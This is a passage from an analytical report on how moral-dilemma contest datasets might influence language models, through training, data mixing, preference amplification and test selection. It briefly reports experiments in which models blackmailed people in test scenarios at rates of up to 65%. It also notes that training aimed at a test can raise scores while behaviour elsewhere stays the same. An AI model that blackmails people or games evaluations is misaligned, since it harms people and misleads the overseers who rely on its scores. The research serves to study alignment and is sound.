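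Claude wrote both the dilemmas and the advice, however, so this required no outside contributors. It also revised each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. Without that revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than before training. If a developer treated contest entries the same way, the process would keep Dana's dilemma but rewrite an answer telling her to keep quiet, unless the constitution supported that answer. Contributors could then influence which problems the model is trained on but have almost no influence over the answers it learns to give.

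The dataset was also small only by a laboratory's standards. The example entry about Dana is roughly 150 tokens long, so 3 million tokens would take about 20,000 such entries. At Microsoft's lower fee, those entries would cost RMB 4 million (roughly $600,000).

Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is more cautious in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account of Kutasov and colleagues, who found the same weakness when they trained on scenarios resembling the test. Test scores improved, but results on separate audits did not. They say they don't fully understand why their better methods work, so nobody can assume that a contest dataset would work too.

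A developer could train a model to tell Dana that she should mention the labelling mistakes, then test whether the model follows its own advice. In the test, a user would ask the model to write the reference and leave the mistakes out. If the model wrote the reference without comment, it would have learned to give advice about honesty but not to follow it.

A written constitution can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In an experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, two models first trained on documents explaining their values. One model's documents connected its taste in cheeses with keeping things affordable, and the other's connected it with being pro-American. Both models then trained on identical data about which cheeses to prefer, and each came to favour the broader value in its own documents. Similarly, if two developers trained models on the same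 dilemmas about references, one model might learn to protect children and the other to be frank about employees.

Such documents can have a large effect even without examples of the behaviour in question. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. However, that round was itself aimed at preventing harm, and one that rewarded something else might have undone more of the earlier moral training.

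### What happens when developers combine the data?

Mixing in other data dilutes a skew only if those data concern the same conflict between values. In an earlier example, self-selection produced a dataset in which 83% of the answers put honesty before loyalty. If a developer added nine dilemmas about honesty and loyalty, with evenly split answers, for each one from the contest, the share would fall to 53%. If the developer added nine programming exercises instead, 83% of the answers about honesty and loyalty in the training data would still favour honesty.

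Developers usually filter data before mixing it. Ziems and colleagues note that developers' own values can enter a model through their definition of high-quality data. A filter that selects for polished prose could remove the nurse's dilemma even after the contest's judges had accepted it.

Synthetic data can magnify a skew in contributors' values. If a developer expanded each contest entry into 200 dilemmas, as *Geometry of Values* did with its handwritten scenarios, one contributor's unusual view of family loyalty could appear in hundreds of examples that seem independent.

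Averaging might sound like a way to soften extreme views. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that training on human feedback mostly aims at average preferences, and so smooths over legitimate differences between people. The usual mathematics can also turn a small majority into a large one. Suppose annotators compare answers A and B, and a share p of them prefers A. In the standard model, if training works perfectly,

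odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here β controls how strongly the developer keeps the model close to its starting point. Developers often set β to about 0.1, which raises the annotators' odds to the tenth power.

In an earlier example, an evenly mixed group of men and women gave a particular answer 55% of the time, and a group that was 89% male gave it about 51% of the time. An initially undecided model would give that answer 88% of the time after training on the mixed group's preferences, but only 60% of the time after training on the mostly male group's. Training would turn a four-point difference between the groups into a 28-point difference between the models. Real training usually stops short of this ideal, and Ali and colleagues measured much smaller effects of gender, but a small skew in the data may not stay small in the model.

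*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) warned that standard training might narrow the range of views that models express. It described three alternatives, in which a model presents several reasonable answers, adopts a perspective on request, or gives different answers in the proportions found in a population.

More recent models do seem to give a narrow range of advice. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to choose between two courses of action in each of 2,262 everyday scenarios, then gave the scenarios to 25 models. Where people split about evenly, the average model gave the same recommendation more than 91% of the time. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time, so a user who switched assistants would rarely have received different advice.

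The models' agreement fits the formula's prediction, but the results can't show that training on averaged preferences caused it, since the models may have been trained on much of the same text. The researchers also told the models to commit to one action, which ruled out answers that present both sides.

Developers could instead try to predict each contributor's judgments separately. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms for doing this on 46 datasets of people's ratings of texts. The algorithms were less accurate for people who often disagreed with others, but not significantly less accurate for people who had supplied fewer ratings. Contributors with unusual views therefore can't count on being predicted more accurately if they write more, although predicting ratings of texts is a different task from predicting answers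 to dilemmas.

### What if the dataset is only a test?

A test affects a model through the people who read its scores. Suppose a developer has three versions of a model and tests them on the dataset in which 83% of the answers favour honesty. One version always puts honesty first and scores 83%, one always puts loyalty first and scores 17%, and one chooses each half the time and scores about 50%. If the developer releases the top scorer, the released model will never put loyalty first, even though half of the eligible people would have done so.

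The same version would win if only 55% of the answers favoured honesty, because the version that always chose honesty would score 55% and the balanced one 50%. Selecting the version with the highest score can turn a slight majority in the answer key into a uniform preference in the released model, even if no model was trained on a contributor's words.

Developers may also train a model specifically to do better on the test. Its score could then improve while its behaviour elsewhere stayed much the same, as with Claude and the workplace scenarios. The contributors' values would then influence the published results but have little effect on users.

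### Has anyone traced a contest dataset into a deployed model?

No one has traced data from any of the moral-data contests described so far into a deployed model. The Microsoft and EthicsNet contests have no public dataset to trace. Models may have been trained on the *Hyperstition for Animals* essays, which are online. Humanity's Last Exam, which excluded moral questions, has been used to test leading models, but this does not show that they were trained on it.

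A developer could measure a contest's influence by training one copy of a model without dilemmas, a second on the contest's dilemmas, and a third on the same number written by a random sample of the public. All three would then answer new dilemmas that neither group had written. A difference between the first copy and the other two would show the effect of training on dilemmas, and a difference between the second and third would show the effect of who wrote them. Ali and colleagues' comparison of raters shows that researchers can run such experiments on small models, but only a developer could run this one on the model it sells.

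Outsiders have a weaker method. An organiser could add a long random string to every copy of the dataset before release, then ask later models to complete the string. A model that can do so has almost certainly trained on a file containing it, but that training may not have changed the advice the model gives.
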